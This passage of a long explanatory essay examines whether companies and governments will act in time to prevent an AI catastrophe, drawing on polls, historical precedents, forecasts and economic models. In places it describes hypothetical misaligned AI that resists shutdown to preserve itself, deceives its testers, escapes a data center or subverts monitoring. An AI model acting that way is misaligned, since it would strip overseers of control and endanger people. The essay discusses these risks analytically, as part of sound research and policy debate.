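# Will companies and governments prevent an AI catastrophe? The case for expecting society to respond in time, and the replies

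## What the objection says and which step of the AI risk argument it denies

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or death on a mass scale. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. One answer is that companies and governments would never let a catastrophe happen, because companies don't want to kill their customers and governments don't want to lose control of their countries to AI.

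The argument behind the warnings has four steps.

1. Companies will build AI systems that are better than people at most intellectual work.
2. Some of these systems may be misaligned, which means that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
3. A misaligned system of that ability could overpower the people who try to correct it or switch it off.
4. Nobody will stop this in time.

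The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio defends the first three steps in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that misalignment is possible because nobody yet knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. Engineers design how a system learns, but what it learns is too complex for them to inspect with confidence. He argues that such a system would be dangerous because an AI with a goal of preserving itself would resist shutdown, and controlling people or getting rid of them is one plausible way to make sure they never shut it down.

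People who expect companies and governments to step in can accept that AI would become dangerous if nobody intervened, and reject only the argument's last step, that nobody will. The intervention might take any form, from better engineering to an outright ban. Many other people reject an earlier step, because they think that machines will never be capable enough to be dangerous, that a computer only does what its programmers tell it, or that someone could always switch the machine off.

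Bengio accepts the objection's logic but doubts that humanity will coordinate well enough. He writes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it would not strictly need to solve the technical problem, because everyone could agree to avoid experiments that risk creating an uncontrolled AI.

The overall risk therefore depends heavily on the fourth step. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks AI would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervened. If she is 90 percent sure that no adequate intervention will come, her estimate of the overall risk is 45 percent. If she is only 10 percent sure of that, her estimate is 5 percent, even though her view of AI itself is the same.

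### Four claims in one sentence

The objection "They wouldn't let it happen" contains four claims: that companies and governments want to prevent a catastrophe, that they will notice it coming, that they are able to act, and that their action will be enough.

A bridge can collapse even though its owner, the drivers who cross it and the inspector who certifies it all want it to stand. Rust may eat through a cable where the inspector has no way to look. She may find the rust but have no legal power to close the road, while the owner has the power but no money for repairs. Or the owner may close one lane and order a new cable for the spring, but the old one snaps in January.

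Most bridges stand, in large part because people want them to. But engineers have also spent generations developing the means to act on that wish. They know how steel fails, they inspect bridges on a schedule, and somebody has the authority to close an unsafe one. The serious dispute about AI is over how much of the equivalent knowledge, inspection and authority exists, or could exist soon enough.

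The least controversial of the four claims is that companies and governments want to avoid a catastrophe. Hardly anyone on either side thinks they are indifferent to extinction. The researcher Stefan Schubert even warns of a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming.

Ability is harder to establish, because the person who wants to act may not control the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that if Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. If he succeeded, a rival company or another country would carry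 on. This is an extreme statement of race dynamics, in which each competitor takes more risk than it would alone because it fears that others will get ahead. Even if race dynamics are milder than this, one executive's wishes would not settle what the industry does.

The last claim is the most demanding, because an adequate response has to come early enough, and be aimed well enough, to prevent the catastrophe. A government could respond by holding hearings, funding an institute and passing a reporting law without preventing it.

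The objection works only if all four claims are true, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives the first claim a 90 percent chance of being true, and each later claim a 90 percent chance if the earlier ones are true, should put the probability of an adequate response at about 66 percent. That is much less certain than "they wouldn't let it happen" suggests, but it would still cut the 50 percent risk in the earlier example to about 17 percent.

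### Three expert versions

Experts who expect society to cope usually defend something more exact than the everyday sentence.

The incentives version of the objection is that companies have a financial reason to make their AI systems controllable, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. This supports the claim that companies want to prevent trouble. It also supports part of the claim that they can, since they build the systems.

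A more political version of the objection expects regulation to follow harm. Governments often write strict rules only after something has gone wrong. On this view, early, limited accidents with AI will show lawmakers the danger and give them the public support to act. This version mainly supports the claim that institutions will notice the danger, but it also supports the claim that they will want to respond.

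Defenders of the slow-diffusion version expect hospitals, banks and armies to take years to hand important work to AI. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across the economy, as distinct from its invention. Slow adoption would give people time to see faults and correct them, which supports the claims that they will notice and that their action will be enough.

A defender of the objection may need more than one of these claims. Someone who expects regulation to follow harm must also assume that the first harms will be survivable and that later ones will not come before lawmakers act. Bengio is unpersuaded by the claims about companies and law. He cites fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide as cases in which profit conflicted with public safety, and he notes that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, while nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

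### Who expects whom to act

The everyday sentence also has a plural subject. "Companies and governments" would step in, but which of them?

Yudkowsky and Soares report that policymakers and the AI industry each tend to expect the other to handle the problem. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another page of the supplement, they write that on visits to Washington they often meet policymakers who think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. In the bridge example, the owner would assume that the inspector would have closed the road if it were unsafe, and the inspector would assume that the owner would have mentioned any rust.

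This is testimony from two campaigners about their own meetings, without a count of who said what. Mutual reliance also does not prove that both sides are mistaken, since one of them might have the problem under control. But it does make hearing the same reassurance from both sides less comforting. If a senator is calm because the engineers are calm, and the engineers are calm because they expect the senator to legislate, their two opinions together are weaker evidence than one independent opinion would be.

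By autumn 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). President Trump had pushed back because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a remark by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, the most egregious example. By their account, he called the underlying risk of human extinction "pretty high" and argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk rises. Pichai was speaking with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in a conversation that the trade news site PPC Land (2025) dates to June 5, 2025. Fridman put his own "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilization,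 at about 10 percent and asked for Pichai's.

Pichai gave no number for p(doom). According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he drew on his experience running a large organization and said that people can achieve almost anything if their incentives are aligned. He said it is very hard to organize all of humanity that way, but if p(doom) is really high, then at some point "all of humanity is aligned in making sure that's not the case". He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

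Windows Central, a technology site that took the quotation from Axios, used "rally" to paraphrase Pichai's answer, and the paraphrase is fair. The transcript has a more serious error, and prints the key sentence in two conflicting versions. In the body of the interview, Pichai says he thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The highlight at the top has "that doesn't mean I think" before the same phrase, which reverses its meaning. Most likely he abandoned one clause and began another. He goes straight on to say "but" he has a lot of faith in humanity rising to meet the moment, and the "but" makes sense only if he has just called the risk high.

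Pichai was answering a casual question aloud, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a worked-out position, but it is a compact example of the objection. He says that people will want to prevent a catastrophe (humanity aligns) and will be able to (people who put their minds to a problem can solve it). He doesn't address whether they will notice the danger, though people won't act on a high risk until they believe it is high. He also says humanity will align "at some point", which leaves open whether that will be early enough.

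### What the public expects

Pollsters have not asked Americans whether they hold this objection, but in 2026 they repeatedly asked about the institutions it relies on. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked a large sample questions about confidence for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked what people expect the federal government to do, which comes closest to the objection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about government's record so far, and AP-NORC asked about the political parties in a poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe.

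| Poll | US adults | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 | How much confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively? | 67% not too much or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 | How much confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too much or none |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
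| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | Will the federal government enact policies that ensure AI is used appropriately? | 47% probably not, 20% certainly not |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | 2,140 | Which party do you trust on AI? | About 40% neither |

Trust in business is no higher in other polls. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released at the end of September, found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

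Partisanship affects some of these answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share who lacked confidence in government regulation rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The questions also ask about "effective" regulation and "responsible" use, and a person who distrusts a company with her job or her data may still trust it not to cause a catastrophe. The polls therefore make it hard to present the objection as an expression of general faith in institutions, but they don't show that the public rejects it.

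Public opinion gives the objection some support. Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Politicians who want to act would have public support, but AI may not be a high priority for those voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

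Surveys of why people dismiss extinction risk are scarce. The most useful is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from 2023. The research group asked 1,101 Americans online whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems matter more, while 23.4 percent denied that AI would cause extinction and 21.6 percent said AI was not a threat yet. Only 8.8 percent, about 30 people, said AI would stay under human control, and most of those meant that machines obey their programmers. A smaller number said society could and would regulate it.

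That low figure is a poor guide to how common the objection is, because the researchers did not weight the sample to match the population and people who write one or two sentences leave their assumptions out. Rethink Priorities makes the second point about the "not yet" group, many of whom seemed to think that a danger that does not exist today needs no attention today. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that society could respond quickly once the danger appeared. Some of these people may therefore hold the objection without having put it into words.

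No survey seems to measure how common the objection is, but one could adapt a question from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked the audience at a Harvard event, which featured a talk by Soares, for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption excludes government action but not what the companies do for their own reasons. The median answer among 89 people was in the 40 to 60 percent range before the event and the 60 to 80 percent range after it. In 2023, AI researchers who answered the same question without the assumption gave a median of 5 percent.

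Most of that gap probably comes from who was asked and when, rather than from the clause. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more than two years of AI progress separate the two surveys. A pollster could ask half of a representative sample the question with the clause and the other half the question without it, to estimate how much of the public's calm depends on expecting someone outside the companies to step in.

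## Does society usually act against disasters it can see coming?

Stefan Schubert bases his idea of a sleepwalk bias on forecasts of disasters that never came. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he cites Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do too little to prevent a bloody revolution, along with later forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources. He also cites Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many stored the year as two digits. Schubert grants that most or all of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe. He argues that they didn't because people worked hard to prevent it, which the forecasters had failed to take into account.

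He gives two causes for the mistake. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The second is that people confuse warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a prediction describes what will happen once everyone has reacted. A doctor who tells a smoker "this will kill you" may mean it as a warning and still expect him to quit. Anyone who takes her words as a prediction will think she is more pessimistic than she is.

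Blurring the line between conditional and flat predictions of disaster can be useful. Schubert points out that "disaster will follow if nobody acts" is not very alarming, since everybody knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster does more to prompt the work that prevents it. He adds that optimistic predictions may also defeat themselves, because a popular forecast that society will cope could leave fewer people working on the problem.

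A reader of Schubert's post brought up the cartoonist Scott Adams's "Law of Slow Moving Disasters", the idea that humanity always avoids a disaster it can see coming slowly. Schubert replied that his own claim was weaker, since he sees sleepwalk bias as one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons may outweigh. He also allowed that people who have thought about extinction for years may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

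### When people do sleepwalk

After reading the comments, Schubert added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and each of them bears on AI.

An AI catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react, depending on how long systems take to go from useful to dangerous. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett recalls that Yudkowsky once imagined a small team in a basement making that transition within weeks or hours. Barnett considers this very unlikely now and expects capabilities to rise noticeably over years. The final part of the transition could still be quick, particularly if AI systems take over the research, and one of Barnett's commenters thought months more likely than years.

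People may also be unable to tell whether a catastrophe is coming. Schubert puts the 2008 financial crisis in this category, and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). AI fits the category well because no instrument measures how close a model is to escaping control, experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty, and a misaligned system that could deceive its testers would look safe.

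People, especially voters, see some dangers but give priority to more immediate concerns. Schubert's example is climate change. AI is another, at least for now, because few American voters rank it among their top issues.

Conflict and free riding can stop people from preventing a disaster they all see coming. Schubert's examples are the First World War for conflict and climate change for free riding, since each country gains if the others cut emissions and it doesn't. AI has both problems. A government that slows its companies down may fear a rival government, as President Trump fears China, and a company that pays for caution shares the benefit with competitors that paid nothing.

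Finally, a problem may be technically harder than people first thought, and AI could be such a case if Bengio is right about misalignment. Even if everyone saw the danger and worked together, they would still fail if the work took thirty years and they had only ten.

AI does badly by these criteria because it is hard to observe, low on voters' lists and caught up in rivalry. It may also prove too fast or too difficult. Schubert suspects that forecasters expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking for every risk, although the real amount varies a good deal, and he recommends modeling it separately for each one. So even if he is right about the bias, a general faith that people rise to the occasion is a weak guide to AI.

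### Disasters averted and disasters missed

Y2K met almost none of these conditions. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew how to fix the fault, and a bank that ignored it would have hurt its own business. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including about $9 billion from the federal government, and gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide.

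January 1, 2000 passed with only minor problems, and many people decided the danger had been overblown. They pointed to South Korea and Russia, which had done little and escaped anyway. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* answers that software patches went out worldwide, so other people's work protected those who hadn't prepared. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. According to Slate, the US Senate committee on Y2K avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent, and no other agency had looked into it since.

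The ozone layer is a better precedent for AI, because the danger was global and companies were making money from the products that caused it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Every country eventually joined, and the layer is slowly recovering. But the treaty came 13 years after the first warning. The few large companies that made most of the CFCs could also develop substitutes to sell, whereas an AI company that gave up its most capable model would have no obvious substitute.

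One reader of Schubert's post replied with a list of failures as examples of "anti-sleepwalk bias", the mistake of assuming that somebody will act. One was 1914, when the crisis took more than a month to become a world war and the diplomats could surely have worked something out. Another was the 2008 financial crisis, before which, the reader said, traders felt free to be reckless because they thought the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions.

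Schubert replied that a case of sleepwalking into disaster does not by itself count against his view. He claims that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, so a counterexample would be a case where forecasters expected action that never came. A historian would have to judge how far 1914 qualifies. If the account of 2008 is accurate, that case does qualify, and it is a problem for anyone who takes comfort from the authorities, because trust in them made the crisis worse.

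The early response to Covid-19 is a more recent test. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used it to ask how institutions would handle a gradual arrival of advanced AI. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff should let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that Covid-19 offered all of these opportunities and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

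Experts had warned for years of an outbreak like Covid-19, and Western governments had at least a month's warning while the epidemic grew in China. Most governments still failed to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing, which would have been cheap. Health authorities had experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the lessons from it did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical.

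Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people who dismiss the danger look like prudent skeptics and people who want early action look panicked. She thought people might not agree that general AI was important until it arrived, an idea she took from Yudkowsky's argument that AI has no "fire alarm". She wasn't sure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

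She later added mixed evidence from the virus's variants. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", and both Britain and Canada imposed travel bans against Omicron after it was already spreading at home. But she believed governments generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

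The comparison is in some ways unfair to governments. A virus that doubles every few days gives them only weeks to act, whereas AI has been improving in public for years. Krakovna's list also leaves out the great success of 2020, the vaccines that were in use by the end of the year. In other ways the epidemic was easier to respond to than AI, because it was a familiar kind of danger and officials could count the dead.

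### Why the cases don't add up to a base rate

One way to estimate how likely society is to act in time would be to count past successes and failures. A reader of Schubert's post proposed something like this, using a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, but admitted that the sample would be hard to put together. Schubert and his critics each picked the cases that came to mind, so his examples mostly ended well and theirs mostly ended badly.

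One reason society's record is hard to measure is that some threats were never real. Suppose disaster followed 5 of 20 famous warnings. That looks like a success rate of 75 percent. But if 10 of the other 15 warnings were false alarms, society faced only 10 real dangers and averted 5 of them, a success rate of 50 percent. It can be hard to tell a false alarm from a success even decades later, as with Y2K.

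Single cases can be just as difficult to score. Thomas Malthus has a reputation for wrongly predicting that the world would run out of food. Another of Schubert's readers objected that Malthus described what would happen if the population grew without limit, which would make his claim a warning rather than a failed prediction. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but the same reader doubted that this counts as foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, since there were several close calls and the Soviet collapse surprised everyone.

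Survivorship also distorts the record. No list of past disasters can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. People would see a perfect record of avoiding extinction whether the past risks had been tiny or large. But people also soon forget dangers that somebody quietly prevented, which makes the record look worse than it is.

The cases support a narrower claim, that people have acted well when they could see the danger, knew a remedy and would themselves have been harmed by ignoring it. They have also done better the second time they faced a danger, as with Omicron, but they would not get a second chance after a catastrophe that ended human control.

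### Barnett's case against "an inattentive humanity"

In November 2023, Barnett thought society was already starting to pay attention to the dangers of AI, so he did not need a base rate. He complained that many stories about AI catastrophe depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". One of his examples was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another AI tries to escape from its data center, and the public forgets each event as fast as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had already found that reaction implausible. He wrote that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to be followed by many more, but this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

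Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit on the subject, Congress held a hearing, and prominent scientists signed both the statement on extinction and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. All this happened while AI's economic effects were still tiny. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI became more capable, though he did not say that the policies of 2023 were enough.

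Barnett also made a testable forecast. Oliver Habryka, who is active in the AI safety community, had told him that governments would not adopt any system of tests that held up against a deceptive model. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that the United States would, before 2035, adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples of methods that would count included testing a model rigorously in a simulation, questioning it after altering its internal settings, and having a second "lie detector" model evaluate its answers. Assuming transformative AI arrived before 2035, he raised the range to 75 to 94 percent.

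The forecast is about whether sensible rules will exist, and Barnett said the methods might not be foolproof. He worried more about clumsy rules than about a lack of rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around digital locks even when nobody infringed a copyright. One commenter was less sure that the trend would last, and thought that people already worried about AI deserved much of the credit for it.

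Biden's executive order on AI, the most prominent item on Barnett's list, lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which prioritizes American leadership in AI, and told his advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that might hinder that goal. The leading AI companies did not pause either.

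California's SB 53, enacted that year, gave Barnett's view more support. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law sets up a channel for AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These can include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during a test designed to bring it out is exempt, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

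This US rule about AI deception came ten years before Barnett's deadline, but he forecast rules that make companies look for deception, and this one covers only deception they have already found. SB 53 also has no systematic way to check that companies comply, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

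Barnett's forecast is still open, and other forecasters seem to share his confidence. An undated listing on Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* shows what appears to be his question at 82 percent. He was right that governments would not ignore AI. The steady tightening of regulation he expected is more doubtful, because federal policy changed direction with the presidency in 2025 while the technology kept advancing.

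### Whether a response comes and whether it works

Steadier progress would not have reassured Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had explained why half a year before Barnett's post, in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023), a reply to two critics. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had suggested that the institute's case for doom was almost more about sociology than computer science. Schubert had noticed that nine of Bensinger's ten published reasons for expecting ruin concerned the AI systems and only one society.

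Bensinger answered that he makes only weak claims about society. He assumes that humanity is not a perfectly coordinated agent that scales its efforts to the size of each problem, and few people would disagree. His strong claims are about how hard it will be to align a superhuman system and then to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If he is right about those, an adequate response requires several unprecedented things to go well together, and he can doubt that they will without any special theory of politics. He wrote that public panic and a wave of bans might delay superintelligence by five years, or even twenty, but that he would still expect a catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035.

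Schubert countered that the probability of doom can't be very high, because whether AI leads to doom depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how society will respond.

Bensinger agreed with much of this, and called uncertainty about society one of the biggest reasons he had any hope. But he thought people can be fairly sure of the outcome while unsure of the details if the task is big enough. A running coach may not know whether a beginner will train two or six times a week, but still be confident that he won't run a two-hour marathon in the spring.

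Schubert's conclusion follows only if some of the responses society might plausibly make would work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent without a response, and that a response is 70 percent likely. The total risk is 15.5 percent if the response cuts the risk to 5 percent (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5), but 33 percent if it cuts the risk only to 30 percent (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 30).

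| Chance that a response comes | Total risk if it cuts the risk to 5% | Total risk if it cuts the risk to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 35% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 31% |

Executive orders and new laws should do little to reassure someone who expects a weak response. Even if they raise her estimate of the chance of a response from 50 to 90 percent, her estimate of the total risk falls by only four points. Uncertainty about how strong the response will be matters more. If she thinks a strong response and a weak one are equally likely, and still puts the chance of any response at 70 percent, her estimate of the total risk should be about 24 percent. This part of Schubert's argument is sound, and it counts against anyone who is nearly certain of doom but not nearly certain that every plausible response would be weak.

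Barnett and Bensinger therefore disagree mainly about how well a response would work, and less about whether one will come. Barnett says he sees no strong evidence that alignment is so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. Bensinger thinks the visible obstacles and the failed attempts so far are strong evidence of this. Progress or failure in alignment research might settle the question, but more news about hearings and summits would not.

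### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Some economists have a reason to expect stronger responses in the future than in the past. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption does less for them, while staying alive becomes more valuable because they have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call safety "a luxury" and apply this reasoning to a whole civilization.

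In their model a single planner runs the world. Technology, *A*, grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a fraction of it, *x*, and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky kinds of production or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment, the hazard rate δ, is

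δ = δ₀ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ₀ sets the overall level of danger. Better technology raises the hazard, and a lower *x* reduces it. Because β is larger than α, the planner can always make the world safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

While the world is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises as technology advances. Past a certain level of wealth, she starts to trade consumption for safety, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow rich. The hazard falls fast enough to give civilization a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Otherwise, catastrophe eventually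 happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, a value from the middle of the range used in macroeconomics.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would spend less time in the dangerous middle period. They chose some of the inputs for clarity, so the shape of the risk curve is more informative than the exact numbers. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

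The planner in this simulation spends nothing on safety for a century. Low spending on safety today therefore doesn't prove that society is ignoring the danger, since a sensible planner might also wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the long delay may be unappealing, and note that spending starts earlier if the first few dollars buy a lot of safety.

The model has changed in response to criticism. In a version Aschenbrenner published in 2020, danger came from consumption. According to a *Summary* of the paper *High risk, low reward*, this was a serious weakness, because the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. In the later version, the hazard depends directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection. They also examine risks that come from developing a technology rather than from having it, as may be the case with AI. They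 find that, with such risks, faster growth could make the world either safer or more dangerous.

The assumption of a single planner is harder to repair. She knows exactly how dangerous the world is, weighs that danger against everything else, and has no rivals. Because β is larger than α, she also has a technical solution she can afford. Her world lacks most of the conditions under which Schubert expects people to sleepwalk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume the best possible policy, and that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the real response to existential risk is far from the best possible, even when judged at a conventional discount rate.

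The assumption that the planner has no rivals matters most for AI, because several companies and governments are building it at once. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms instead. They find that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative, a gamble a single planner would refuse.

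## Do companies profit from making AI controllable?

Companies that race each other still need customers. The incentives version of the objection is based on what those customers will pay for, and it has five premises.

1. Customers pay for AI systems that follow instructions.
2. Misaligned systems follow instructions less well, so they are worth less.
3. Misaligned systems will fail in small ways before any of them can fail catastrophically.
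4. Developers will respond by fixing the cause of these failures, and won't just patch the symptoms.
5. Extinction would kill the developers too, so they have a reason to be careful even where sales don't give them one.

Few people defend the whole list. Most argue for the part they know best and take the rest for granted.

### Why customers might avoid dangerous AI

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the case about customers in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She imagines a range of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees. The simplest is an ordinary thermostat. A cleverer one also controls the windows. The most extreme one upgrades the house, pays for research and builds "a vast mining empire", all to keep the temperature right. People fear this last kind because a machine that pursues its goal by every available means will try to get resources that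 people are using.

Companies have some reason to build systems that work out their own strategy, since this saves their owners the trouble. But if such systems are as hard to direct as pessimists believe, they will also do small unwanted things in everyday use, and buyers will object. Grace therefore expects demand to favor systems that pursue a goal well enough to be useful and no further. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

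Even a perfectly aligned system is worth less to a buyer who can't verify that it is aligned. Where trust matters, the buyer may give the job to a person using simpler software, unless the AI is so much better that the risk seems worth taking.

Grace concedes that the market will probably settle on more autonomy than is best for society, because some of the side effects "will be harms to others". She also presents her essay as a list of gaps in the usual argument for AI risk, and acknowledges that others might be able to fill them.

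### Shah's 90 percent

Rohin Shah is the best-known defender of the premises about early failures. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he gave a rough 90 percent chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of goals of their own. The estimate excluded misuse of AI, and it also excluded a gradual loss of control to AI without extinction, which he said still seemed "totally possible". It assumed that the AI safety field vanished but that its existing work survived and conscientious AI researchers carried on. He had not adjusted the figure for what other researchers believed, and he said at the time that 90 percent felt far too confident.

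His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Weaker systems would then fail first, in ways people could survive, and researchers would fix the underlying problem. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at around 70 percent or more, though he trusted that figure even less.

Shah knew that others doubted the underlying problem would be fixed, and he offered fairness research as evidence that it would. After someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept selling the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is fair for faults that society can live with during repairs, but it is less reassuring about a system that might seize power, because the danger there comes from using the system before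 it is fixed.

He also argued that developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. A country can gain from threatening nuclear war because the bombs would fall on the other side, but an uncontrolled AI would also threaten its makers. He thought that even if the United States and China each believed the first to build AGI would win everything, neither would race ahead without regard for safety.

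Shah now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. He was still optimistic in an interview published in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Speaking for himself, not Google, he said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he found it plausible enough to spend his career on. He still expected to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them.

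But he took little comfort from the good behavior of current models, which his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called most people's biggest source of optimism. Shah originally worried about systems whose reasoning people can't follow well enough to supervise. He said existing models had mostly not reached that point, so success in controlling them was weak evidence about later ones. Because Shah is an optimist who works on the problem, his doubts matter for anyone who defends the incentive argument by pointing to obedient chatbots.

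### Safety work that pays for itself

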